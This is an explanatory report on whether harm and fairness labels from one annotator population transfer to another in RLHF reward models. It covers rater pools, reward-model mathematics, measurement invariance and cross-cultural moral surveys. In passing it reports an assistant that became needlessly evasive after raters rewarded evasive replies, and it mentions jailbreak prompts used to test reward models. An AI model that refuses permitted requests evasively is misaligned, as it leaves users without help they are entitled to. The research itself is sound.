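# Whether harm and fairness labels carry over from one annotator population to another

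## How rater judgements become a reward model, and who the raters are

Companies that build chatbots and other generative AI systems pay people, called raters or annotators, to judge what those systems produce. A rater reads an output and records whether it is harmful or unfair, or which of two outputs is better. This record is called a label. The company uses many labels to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how the raters would judge outputs they have never seen. The company then uses this model's scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of one public collection of labels, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies that have adopted RLHF to reduce harm.

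In the best-documented cases, a few dozen people supplied most of the judgements behind a system that people in most countries may end up using. If those users would have judged the same outputs differently, the system follows standards of harm and fairness that they do not share. How often this happens has to be measured, and it may depend on the kind of label as much as on the country.

### From one choice to a score

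*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its harm labels. Raters chatted with the model and tried to provoke harmful replies, a practice known as red-teaming. A rater might ask how to get into a neighbour's email account, see one response that gave instructions and one that declined, and pick the more harmful one. The conversation then continued, and a typical one yielded about four such choices. Raters also marked how strong each preference was. Anthropic dropped the choices with the weakest mark and counted the rest equally, regardless of how much worse the chosen reply was.

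The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. The Bradley-Terry formula links these numbers to the raters' choices:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) do this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. They minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where x is the prompt, y_w the response the rater preferred and y_l the other one. To get more pairs from each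 sitting, they had raters rank between four and nine responses at a time, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

The formula has no term for the rater, which matters when populations disagree. If 60% of raters prefer a, the best-fitting gap in scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, whether the other 40% were guessing or all come from one region where people prefer b. If two groups supply equal numbers of labels, and one prefers a by 80 to 20 while the other prefers b by the same margin, the best-fitting gap is zero, the same as for two responses that nobody can tell apart.

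The scores also have no natural zero, because adding the same constant to all of them changes no predicted choice. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the example answers written by their raters averaged 0.

In the last stage the chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a training algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is roughly

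r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this stage began. The subtracted term penalises drift from π₀, which limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Through r, the raters' choices therefore affect how the chatbot answers requests that no rater has seen, and so do any habits of judgement the raters share.

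### Kinds of label, and what "fair" refers to

The email example produces a preference label, which records which of two outputs a rater judged better, in this case less harmful. An absolute label rates a single output, either in a category such as safe or unsafe or on a numerical scale. OpenAI's raters gave both kinds of label. Before ranking the outputs, they scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. Unlike an absolute label, a preference label doesn't separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, because one output can be worse than the other even when both are harmless or both are vile.

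The wording of the question also determines whose judgement the label records. Ouyang and colleagues at first had raters mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the item because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. In the final evaluation, they told raters comparing outputs that were untruthful or harmful in different ways to consider which was more likely to harm an end user. For borderline cases, raters were to consider which output they would rather receive themselves. A rater in Manila has to guess about strangers to answer the first question, while her answer to the second records her own preference. Anthropic largely let raters apply their own sense of what was harmful.

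"Fairness" covers at least three different judgements:

- **Division of goods.** Does a split of money, work or risk give each person a proper share? The thing under judgement is an allocation.
- **Equal treatment.** Does a system treat two groups alike? This shows only when someone sets outputs about different groups side by side. Bai and colleagues, for example, measured the sentiment of model text about different races and religions, and found that RLHF improved it for every group without removing the bias. A rater who sees one answer about one group cannot give this verdict.
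- **Stereotyping.** Does a text attach a trait to a group? CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that Ouyang and colleagues used, contains pairs of sentences such as one in which Carl "was an especially hard worker" and one in which Jerome was. The test is whether a model finds one version likelier than the other.

Two populations could agree closely about stereotypes and still divide a sum of money quite differently, so evidence about one judgement is weak evidence about the other.

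### Who has done the rating

The early rater pools are the best documented. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports a survey of the people who compared summaries for OpenAI. They had a range of nationalities and educational backgrounds but were "more likely to be White and American".

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other nationalities had one respondent each (5%). Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. OpenAI had screened candidates on how well they agreed with its own researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement both for flagging sensitive text and for comparing outputs. The nationality figures are not evidence that the labels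 represent those countries, because the screened contractors were not a random sample of their countries' populations and over 96% of the text was in English.

Anthropic's pool for its helpful-and-harmless data was geographically narrower. Bai and colleagues recruited US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and added others from Upwork. When the company chose which workers to keep, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. It selected workers for the quality of their writing in the conversations and did not filter on agreement. The company also tried an international pool and judged its data considerably worse on spot checks. Bai and colleagues say they did not study the difference systematically, so it is hard to know how much of it came from carelessness or weaker English and how much from a different view of what makes a good answer.

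Later rater pools are much harder to describe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose culture this kind of training reflects, notes that OpenAI discloses few details about how it collects feedback. The paper also says that letting every ChatGPT user send feedback, in 193 countries by January 2024, makes the pool significantly more diverse. That widens the pool of possible raters, but those who respond may not be representative of all users.

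The most systematic check on disclosure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 points. One point covers how a company pays the workers who produce its training data, where they are located and what labour protections they have. Companies averaged 31% on the twelve data acquisition points, which include this one. Google earned 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%. IBM earned all twelve points, including the one on workers, while xAI, Mistral and Midjourney earned none. These scores describe the flagship models of spring 2025. They may understate what some companies would be willing to disclose, since Anthropic and five others submitted no report and Wan and colleagues scored them from public documents.

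Language models now do some of the rating. In *Constitutional AI*, a follow-up to its 2022 work, Anthropic had a language model make the harm comparisons by applying a list of written principles. It did so partly because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) describes model judges as widely adopted in alignment research. It is difficult to establish from the transparency index how companies now divide the work between people and models, because the index has points for the sources and purpose of synthetic data but none for the share of preference labels that models supply. The question of population remains when a model does the rating, because people wrote the principles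 and the model learned what "harmful" means from text by particular people.

Most research datasets do not fill the gap. Saakyan and colleagues followed citations from prominent safety datasets and searched the main conferences in language processing, machine learning, computer vision and fairness for the terms "culture", "dataset" and "safety", which gave 1,062 candidate records. Only eight datasets reported both their raters' demographics (such as age and gender) and geographic background. This small count is more informative than the ratio of eight to 1,062. A keyword search of this kind also catches papers that contain no ratings, so the ratio is not the share of safety datasets that report both.

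DIVE and CulturalFrames contain ratings of generated images, and PRISM and DICES-990 contain ratings of chatbot conversations. NLPositionality, D3 and CREHate cover hateful or offensive text, and Severity covers how serious people think 66 harmful topics are.

| Dataset | Raters | Items | Average raters per item | Rater background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 636 | 1,000 | 32 | Residents of the UK and US, born in 10 or more countries |
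| CulturalFrames | 379 | 3,500 | 3 | 10 or more countries |
| PRISM | 1,300 | 7,500 | 1 | 10 or more countries |
| DICES-990 | 119 | 990 | 52 | US, India |
| NLPositionality | 505 | 299 | 18 | 10 or more countries |
| D3 | 4,300 | 4,600 | 30 | 10 or more countries |
| CREHate | 1,000 | 1,600 | 26 | Australia, UK, US, Singapore, South Africa |
| Severity | 1,400 | 66 | 742 | Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Philippines, Turkey, US, Vietnam |

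Even these eight datasets differ in the comparisons they allow. D3, CREHate, DICES-990 and Severity have a crossed design, in which raters from every population judge the same items. In CulturalFrames each culture's raters saw their own set of images, and in PRISM each participant rated their own conversation, so neither allows a direct comparison on shared items. About 97% of the raters in NLPositionality came from a single cultural zone, a group of countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey. No dataset balanced its raters on both culture and demographics. Saakyan and colleagues found that cultural zone helps to predict ratings in most of the eight, but they analysed absolute labels, whereas the reward models described above learn from preference labels.

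### What it means for labels to transfer

The source population is the people who labelled a developer's data, and the target population is the people whose judgements the developer wants those labels to represent. For Anthropic's 2022 data, the source population is mostly a small set of American crowdworkers, and the target population depends on where the company offers the product. Labels transfer when they predict the target population's judgements about as well as that population's own labels do.

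The comparison with the target's own labels is necessary because people from the same population don't always agree with each other. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training labels agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If labels from another country matched an individual contractor's choices 70% of the time, they would be nearly as good a guide to those choices as another contractor's labels, even though both would look poor against a standard of 100%. The agreement between two panels from the same population is the noise ceiling, the most that anyone can expect labels from outside to reach.

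An agreement rate is very hard to interpret without knowing the highest rate one could expect. Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which they call poor compared with similar projects. The two groups may have held different views of harm and helpfulness, or many pairs of responses may have been hard to tell apart. Knowing how often two crowdworkers agreed on the same pairs would show which explanation is right.

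The ceiling on agreement can also vary within a country or labour market. OpenAI hired more contractors from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, somewhat more than the screened group. The ceiling also depends on panel size. If every rater independently sides with the majority view 84% of the time, two individuals agree on about 73% of items, but the majority votes of two five-person panels agree on about 94%. Real items differ in difficulty, so the gain in practice would be smaller. A fair test therefore compares source and target panels of equal size on the same items.

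A low ceiling also makes the test easy to pass. If the target population splits evenly on each item in a set, its own labels predict an individual's choice no better than chance, and labels from any other population will predict it about as well.

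## What has to hold for a label to carry over to another population

A reward model trained on American labels can misjudge what Indonesians consider harmful, either because Indonesian users ask about things the American raters never saw or because they judge the same answers differently. More labels from the same Americans can help with unfamiliar topics, but not with differences in judgement.

### Different items and different judgements

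Let x stand for an item that a rater judges (a prompt with one response, or with two) and y for the label. P(x) describes how often each item turns up, and P(y|x) is the share of a population that would give item x the label y. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines covariate shift as a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Its example is a classifier that is trained only on photographs to tell cats from dogs and is then given only cartoons. The items have changed, but people still agree about which cartoons show cats.

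A change in P(y|x) is called concept shift. The textbook's chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates it with soft drinks, whose names vary by region in the United States. The right label for the same drink therefore depends on who is labeling it.

Under pure covariate shift, where only the mix of prompts changes, a developer can have the old raters label the new prompts, because their judgements still match those of the target population. This doesn't work under concept shift, where the two populations judge the same prompts differently, because the old raters would only add more wrong labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind for any learning system, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in how labels depend on items. Adapting a model to the change requires outside information, such as newly labelled examples,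 which for harm labels have to come from the target population.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey, notes that a reward model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and new people. In practice the two shifts often occur together, because new people can bring new prompts. Anthropic's raters, for example, wrote their own prompts. If a company repeated that exercise in Cairo and Ohio, and the Cairo raters asked mostly about religion while the Ohio raters asked mostly about drugs, a gap in the share of harmful responses could reflect either the different topics or differences in how the raters judged harm. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists this sort of confounding by user-specific factors among the persistent obstacles to reliable reward models. A crossed design removes this confounding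 because both groups rate the same items.

### Three ways to disagree about the same item

Suppose two populations, A and B, agree that three responses have harms of 2, 4 and 6, but there is a threshold shift between them: A draws the line between safe and unsafe at 5, and B draws it at 3. Only B calls the response at 4 unsafe, so A's absolute label for that response would not carry over to B. A's preference labels would all carry over, because both populations rank the three responses in the same order.

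The preference labels carry over because they contain no information about where either line falls. A developer who only wants to train a chatbot towards less harmful answers doesn't need that information, but a developer who also uses the reward model to block every answer below a certain score does. Reward scores have no natural zero, so the developer can't work out B's cut-off from A's comparisons. In this simple case the cut-off is the only missing number, and a small set of absolute labels from B might be enough to find it.

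The other two kinds of disagreement are more fundamental. In re-ordering, the populations disagree about which of two responses is worse. In a construct difference, they use the word "harm" to mean different things.

Survey researchers have a long-standing framework for such problems. They need to know whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in every country, a property they call measurement invariance. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, give the standard definition: the relation between people's answers and the underlying trait must not depend on which group they belong to. The usual model for one question is

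answer = τ + λ × trait + error

Here τ, the intercept, is the expected answer when the trait is at zero, and λ, the loading, is how strongly the answer responds to the trait. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, describe three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

- **Configural invariance.** The same questions measure the trait in every group.
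- **Metric invariance.** The loadings are also equal, so a one-unit rise in the trait has the same meaning everywhere. Researchers can then compare correlations between groups.
- **Scalar invariance.** The intercepts are equal as well, which researchers need before they compare group averages.

In a survey the trait belongs to the person who answers. In labelling it belongs to the output, and the groups are populations of raters. Suppose that harm has two parts, danger and insult. A population's rating of an output is then

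rating = τ + λ₁ × danger + λ₂ × insult + error

If two populations differ only in τ, all ratings move by the same amount and keep their order, but the order can change if the populations differ in the weights. Suppose one response has danger 4 and insult 1, and a second has danger 2 and insult 4. A population with weights of 1 for danger and 0.5 for insult rates them 4.5 and 4. With the weights swapped, the ratings are 3 and 5, so the second response is now rated as more harmful. If a population gives insult no weight because it doesn't regard insult as harm, it has a different construct of harm. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a configural failure means that the groups have different constructs in mind or that different questions measure the same construct, and in either case their scores are not comparable.

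| Level of invariance | What must match | Result of a mismatch | Labels at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which parts count as harm | Construct difference | Absolute and preference |
| Metric | The weight of each part | Re-ordering | Absolute and preference |
| Scalar | The intercept, τ | Threshold shift | Absolute |

The correspondence isn't exact. If one population's weights are all double the other's, metric invariance fails but the outputs stay in the same order. A difference in intercepts can change the order if it applies only to some topics. Survey researchers allow for such differences. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument*, for example, describes intercept differences as a bias in particular questions. If population B adds two points to anything about religion and nothing to other topics, a religious joke that A rates 3 gets a 5 from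 B, which puts it above a piece of medical advice that both rate 4. Preference labels are sure to stay the same under a threshold shift only when the shift is equal for both responses in the pair.

Questionnaire research gives some reason to expect absolute labels in particular to carry over poorly. Van De Schoot and colleagues report that strict forms of invariance rarely hold. In *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, for instance, loadings matched across Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples but intercepts did not. Van De Schoot and colleagues also describe approximate invariance, a more lenient standard that tolerates many small differences between groups. That standard is closer to what a developer needs, since small differences in weights may leave most comparisons unchanged.

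### When raters weigh harm against helpfulness

The protection that preference labels enjoy depends on the question. Anthropic asked its raters which response was more harmful. A rater who has to pick the better response overall must also decide how much harm to accept for how much help. A simple model of that decision is

preference = helpfulness − w × harm

where w is the weight a population gives to harm. Consider a response with helpfulness 8 and harm 4, and a more cautious one with helpfulness 5 and harm 1. When w is 0.5, the more helpful response wins by 6 to 4.5. When w is 2, it loses by 0 to 3. The two populations agree about how helpful and how harmful each response is, and their preference labels are still opposite.

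The break-even weight for this pair is 1, the difference in helpfulness (3) divided by the difference in harm (3). The label carries over whenever both populations' weights are above 1 or both are below it. Every pair has its own break-even weight, so two populations with weights of 0.5 and 2 would disagree about this pair but agree about one where a large gain in helpfulness comes with very little extra harm. They would also agree whenever one response is both more helpful and less harmful.

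A threshold shift can also reverse an overall preference when the weights are equal. Suppose people ignore harm below a threshold and subtract 4 points for each unit above it. With the threshold at 5, neither response is penalized, and the more helpful one wins 8 to 5. With the threshold at 3, the more helpful response loses 4 points because its harm is 4, and the other response wins 5 to 4.

Differences in what people want should not stop labels from carrying over if everyone avoids the same dangers strongly enough. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, model this case by giving each user a reward with a personal part and a penalty, K, for anything unsafe. They prove that if K is large enough, every user prefers every safe option to every unsafe one, and so does a reward model trained on unlimited data from all of them. For a single response, K has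 to exceed twice the largest personal value. If personal values run from −5 to 5, a penalty above 10 puts the most attractive unsafe response below the least attractive safe one.

The proof assumes that all users have the same list of unsafe things. If two populations draw their lines at 3 and 5, a response with harm 4 is on only one population's list. The guarantee therefore covers only responses that both populations classify the same way, which makes it most useful for grave harms and least useful for borderline ones.

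Sometimes the developer sets the trade-off between helpfulness and avoiding harm unintentionally. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harm comparisons or both. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer indicated which criterion applied. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained for helpfulness preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harm in 3.7% and the combined one in 25.1%. The combined model's trade-off came from mixing the two sets of labels, and no rater had chosen it.

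### What pooling does to the scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's country and income are usually hidden context. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Low-income students prefer an answer that mentions the Pell Grant, a form of federal aid, while high-income students prefer one that doesn't.

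If low-income students make up 60% of the raters and each group is unanimous, the best-fitting gap in reward is 0.41, as for any 60–40 split. If they make up 20%, the gap is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, so the reward model gives a higher reward for leaving the grant out, even though each group's preferences are unchanged.

Later training can magnify the difference. In the standard setup, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving X over Y by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight of the drift penalty. If β is 0.2, a gap of 0.41 multiplies those odds by about 7.6, and a gap of −1.39 divides them by about 1,000.

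A developer can correct for this only if they know which group the rater who gave each label belongs to. If a share s of the target population belongs to one group and the rest belong to another, the proportion of the target population that prefers X is s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₂. Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of the first and second groups that prefer X. The developer can estimate them from the raters' labels, provided that each group prefers X at the same rate in both populations.

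Pooling has a less obvious effect when there are more than two responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which here is a response's average chance of winning against the other responses in the set. The proof uses the fact that, in the best-fitting model, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one.

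average over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = average over c of P(a preferred to c)

The left side rises with r(a), so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set, and a model that can give each response any score independently of the rest. It still holds if training includes a standard penalty on large scores. Halpern and colleagues restate it for any sampling method, showing that the model ranks responses by how often they beat a response drawn by that method.

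In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of the population prefer response a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. Response a beats each of the others by a majority, but its Borda count is 0.57, lower than b's 0.60 (counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win). The reward model ranks by Borda count, so it puts b first.

This ranking depends on q, the share of responses in the pool that are c. The win rate of a exceeds that of b by 0.1 − 0.4q, so a comes first when q is below a quarter and b comes first when it is above. Covariate shift can therefore reverse a reward model's ranking even when every rater judges every pair exactly as before. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the developer sampled whenever the Bradley-Terry formula cannot reproduce the raters' choices exactly.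 The formula usually cannot do so when the raters are a mixture of groups with different views.

Paraphrases can have the same effect, since a chatbot that produces c in five slightly different wordings raises c's share of the pool. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) sets out a formal requirement that adding near-copies of a response barely change the rewards. Halpern and colleagues report that standard Bradley-Terry training does not meet it.

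If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common in prominent systems, the model instead ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win (the Copeland rule). In the example above, response a then comes first. Majority voting can hide a large difference between populations or exaggerate a small one. If a response has 90% support in one population and 55% in another, both populations produce the same label, but 52% and 48% produce opposite labels.

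Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case in which half the raters gain 3 points from a response and half lose 1, and another in which half gain 1 and half lose 3. Raters split 50–50 between each response and an alternative worth 0, although the average effect is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if individual opinions vary around the average in the same way for every response. That condition fails for a response about the Pell Grant, which matters enormously to a few students and very little to the rest. A developer who wants to maximise the target population's average benefit may therefore fail even with labels from that population.

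#### Groups within a population

People in the same country rarely all agree. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) define a hidden-context group as a set of raters who all rank the items in the same order. They argue that a single reward fitted to several such groups will be either suboptimal for all of them or unfair to some. Suppose one group ranks four responses x, m, n, y and an equally large group ranks them y, m, n, x. The Borda winner is m, which is neither group's first choice. A test of transfer cannot settle whether that is a failure or a reasonable compromise, because the answer depends on values.

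When one group supplies most of the data, its ranking can completely displace the others. Lin and Brown derive a share of the data above which this is certain to happen. For ten responses, that share is 60% if any two responses the groups order differently have at least five others between them in the dominant group's ranking. It rises to 90% if the groups disagree about responses that are next to each other in that ranking. Lin and Brown also trained reward models for simulated movement tasks in which the majority supplied ten times as much data as the other users. The models still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but gave too much reward to what the majority wanted.

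On this view, nationality matters to the extent that it changes the mix of groups. Two countries with the same groups in the same proportions would produce the same reward model, even if people within each country disagreed with one another. A company could get different reward models from a single country if it recruited one annotator pool from students and another from retired people.

A real reward model scores all responses with one set of parameters, so its scores cannot be set independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank two responses in the opposite order to every rater, because fitting other comparisons moves the shared parameters the other way. A reward model's failure in a new country is therefore weak evidence that the labels failed to carry over. It is better to compare the two populations' labels directly before attributing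 the failure to the labels or the model.

### How much agreement to expect

The noise ceiling for a single item follows from how evenly the population splits on it. Suppose that 70% of a population calls an item unsafe and that a developer draws a panel of five people at random. The majority of the panel votes "unsafe" if three, four or five members do, which has probability

Q = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

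Two independent panels agree if both majorities vote "unsafe" or both vote "safe":

Q² + (1 − Q)² = 0.700 + 0.027 = 0.727

So the noise ceiling for this item is only about 73% with panels of five. The same calculation gives these agreement rates for other splits and panel sizes.

| Share calling the item unsafe | Two individuals | Two panels of 5 | Two panels of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
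| 60% | 52% | 57% | 66% |
| 70% | 58% | 73% | 90% |
| 80% | 68% | 89% | 99% |
| 90% | 82% | 98% | Over 99% |

The ceiling for a dataset is the average of its items' ceilings, so it depends heavily on how many items are contentious. Larger panels quickly raise the ceiling for an item with a 70–30 split but don't change it for an item with an even split. The calculation also assumes that raters are independent draws from the population, so two panels given the same training by the same vendor may agree more often than it predicts.

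Now suppose that 60% of the source population calls the item unsafe, against 70% of the target population. With a panel of five from each, the majority labels agree about 62% of the time and disagree about 38%. Two panels from the target population would still disagree about 27% of the time, so the difference between the populations accounts for only 11 of the 38 points.

If 90% of the source population calls the item unsafe, its panel agrees with the target's panel about 83% of the time, which is above the ceiling. Panel majorities vary less when the population is more unanimous, and here they usually fall on the same side as most of the target population. The ceiling is thus a benchmark for equally large panels with similar internal agreement, and outside labels can occasionally beat it. Agreement on this item cannot exceed 84%, the rate at which a target panel sides with its own population's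 majority.

A high score of this kind can hide a real difference. If the 90% and 70% were shares of people who preferred one response to another, the fitted reward gaps would be 2.20 and 0.85. Anyone training a reward model on the individual labels should therefore compare the shares as well as the majorities.

### Where theory predicts transfer

These arguments lead to five claims that evidence could support or contradict.

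1. **Harm-only preference labels should come closer to their noise ceiling than absolute labels do on the same items.** If only the absolute labels fall short, a threshold shift is the likely cause. If both fall short, the populations probably order harms differently or mean different things by the word.
2. **Comparisons within one type of harm should transfer better than comparisons between types.** Two insults call for the same weights, whereas an insult and a dangerous instruction require a rater to decide how much each kind of harm counts.
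3. **Overall preferences should transfer when one response is both more helpful and less harmful, or when the harm is so grave that neither population would accept it for any amount of help.** Most failures should occur between these cases, where a moderate harm brings a real benefit.
4. **Narrow questions should transfer better than broad ones.** Raters in two countries have more room to differ over whether a text is "harmful" or "unfair" than over whether it contains instructions for making a weapon.
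5. **Reweighting should repair a pooled set of labels if the populations differ only in their mix of groups.** This requires that people of the same age, religion or income judge alike in both places. If a gap remains after the developer has matched the groups, either country has an effect of its own or the developer has matched on the wrong characteristics.

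## Surveys of what people in different countries count as harmful, unfair or immoral

Psychologists have asked people in dozens of countries what they regard as harmful, unfair or immoral. Few of the questions concern anything a chatbot might write, so the answers can't show directly whether labels carry over. They do give some idea of whether a failure is likely to be a threshold shift, a re-ordering or a construct difference.

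### How broadly people understand harm

The meaning of a word like "bullying" can widen to include milder cases, such as office pranks that embarrass someone, or new kinds of case, such as cruel messages posted online. Psychologists call this gradual widening concept creep. McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, measured how the breadth of such concepts differs between people living at the same time. Two populations' labels differ by a threshold shift if one population counts milder cases as bullying than the other does, and the populations have different constructs if one counts kinds of case that the other leaves out altogether.

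The scale consists of 40 vignettes, ten each on bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. In one, a woman sees two African American men walking towards her in a shopping mall, and she clutches her purse and speeds up without realising it. Respondents rate from 1 to 6 how strongly they agree that this is an example of prejudice. In another, they judge whether it is trauma when a fifteen-year-old boy has trouble making friends after his family moves to a different state. A respondent's score is the average of all 40 answers, and a higher score means a broader concept of harm. Each answer is in effect an absolute label on a short text, so the scale is closer to safety labelling than most moral questionnaires are.

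People who defined one of the four concepts broadly tended to define the others broadly too, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.50 across three studies. Among 301 Americans, those with broader concepts tended to have a stronger moral concern about harm (a correlation of 0.44) and more liberal politics (0.40), while age made no significant difference. Two pools of American raters could therefore label different numbers of outputs "harmful" just because one pool was more liberal.

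McGrath and Haslam also checked whether some respondents simply applied all categories broadly, by asking questions such as whether yeast is an animal. Americans who applied ordinary categories broadly had slightly broader concepts of harm (0.22), while people in an Australian sample who did so had slightly narrower ones (−0.12). McGrath and Haslam thought it plausible that cultural differences played a part.

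That sample of 341 psychology undergraduates also allows a rough comparison of the two countries. The average score was 4.24 in Australia, against 4.15 and 4.13 in two samples of American crowdworkers. This small gap partly reflects who took part. Women had broader concepts than men in both countries, and they made up three-quarters of the Australian sample but less than half of the second American one. Men averaged 4.04 in both of these samples. If the Australian sample had had the same ratio of women to men as the second American one, its average would have been about 4.17, and the gap between the two would have been roughly two-thirds smaller. The students were also about 16 years younger on average, and McGrath and Haslam did not test whether the scale measures the same thing in both countries (measurement invariance).

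No later study appears to have used the scale to compare countries. *Inclusiveness of the Concept of Mental Disorder and Differences in Help-Seeking* (Tse and Haslam, 2021) measured how broadly people understood mental disorder, but only within the United States, among 102 Asian Americans and 110 White Americans. *Individual differences in the expansiveness of mental disorder concepts* (Tse and Haslam, 2023) introduced two scales that would be better suited to comparing countries. One measures how severe a condition must be before people call it a disorder, and the other measures the range of conditions they include, so researchers could tell a threshold shift from a construct difference.

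How broadly people define a harm also predicts how they judge particular cases. Chan and Haslam (2019), in *Broad concepts of sexism predict polarized moral judgments of victims and perpetrators*, measured how broadly 201 Americans understood sexual harassment and gender discrimination, and had them judge an incident of workplace sexism. According to McGrath and Haslam, the breadth of participants' concepts predicted concern for the victim and condemnation of the perpetrators better than their politics or gender.

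The examples people have just seen can change their judgement too. Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023) gave 1,819 Americans marginal, severe or mixed examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment, and reported the result in their title, *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*. Labelling instructions full of borderline examples might have the same effect on raters, and using different instructions in each country could create a difference between their raters that wasn't there before.

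### Two meanings of "unfair"

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 questions and is based on the theory that people everywhere build their moral codes on at least five concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how relevant various considerations, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, are when they decide what is right. They also agree or disagree with moral statements. In the original version, each person gets one score for fairness.

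Two raters can give fairness the same survey score, both calling it extremely important, and still judge the same case in opposite ways. Suppose a chatbot recommends that two colleagues split a £1,000 bonus equally, although one of them did three-quarters of the work. A rater who thinks fairness means equality will approve, while one who thinks it means reward in proportion to contribution will object.

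The second version of the questionnaire replaces the fairness score with separate scores for equality and proportionality. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, a news report on the research, the new version captures morality across cultures better than the old one. Adding its scores increased the variance explained in other psychological measures by an average of 13.7%. The researchers concluded that the foundations depend on culture and are not universal.

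Populations can differ in what they mean by fairness, which is a construct difference. If a developer asks annotators which of two pay recommendations is fairer, a population that favours equality may choose one and a population that favours proportionality may choose the other. A narrower question, such as which recommendation matches pay more closely to work done, removes the ambiguity, but the developer then has to find out separately which principle the target population prefers.

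Neither version covers stereotyping. The nearest evidence is from McGrath and Haslam's vignettes on prejudice, where the Australian students averaged 4.53 and the two American samples 4.32 and 4.27, the widest gap among the four concepts.

Differences within countries are usually much larger than differences between them. *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality* (Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2023) analyses a survey of 50,396 people in 67 countries. One of the survey's four measures covers the moral importance of seven kinds of cooperation, including returning favours and dividing resources. After adjustment for age, gender, social status and national income inequality, country accounted for about 10% of the remaining variance in this measure, and for between 4% and 12% across all four. The rest is variation between people in the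 same country or noise in their answers, so nationality is a weak guide to any one rater's judgements of fairness. Country averages can still differ enough to change a majority vote on a borderline item.

### Harmful acts and indecent acts

People may condemn an act because it hurts someone or because they find it indecent. If one population calls both kinds of act "immoral" and another uses the word mainly for harmful acts, "immoral" labels from one will not carry over to the other.

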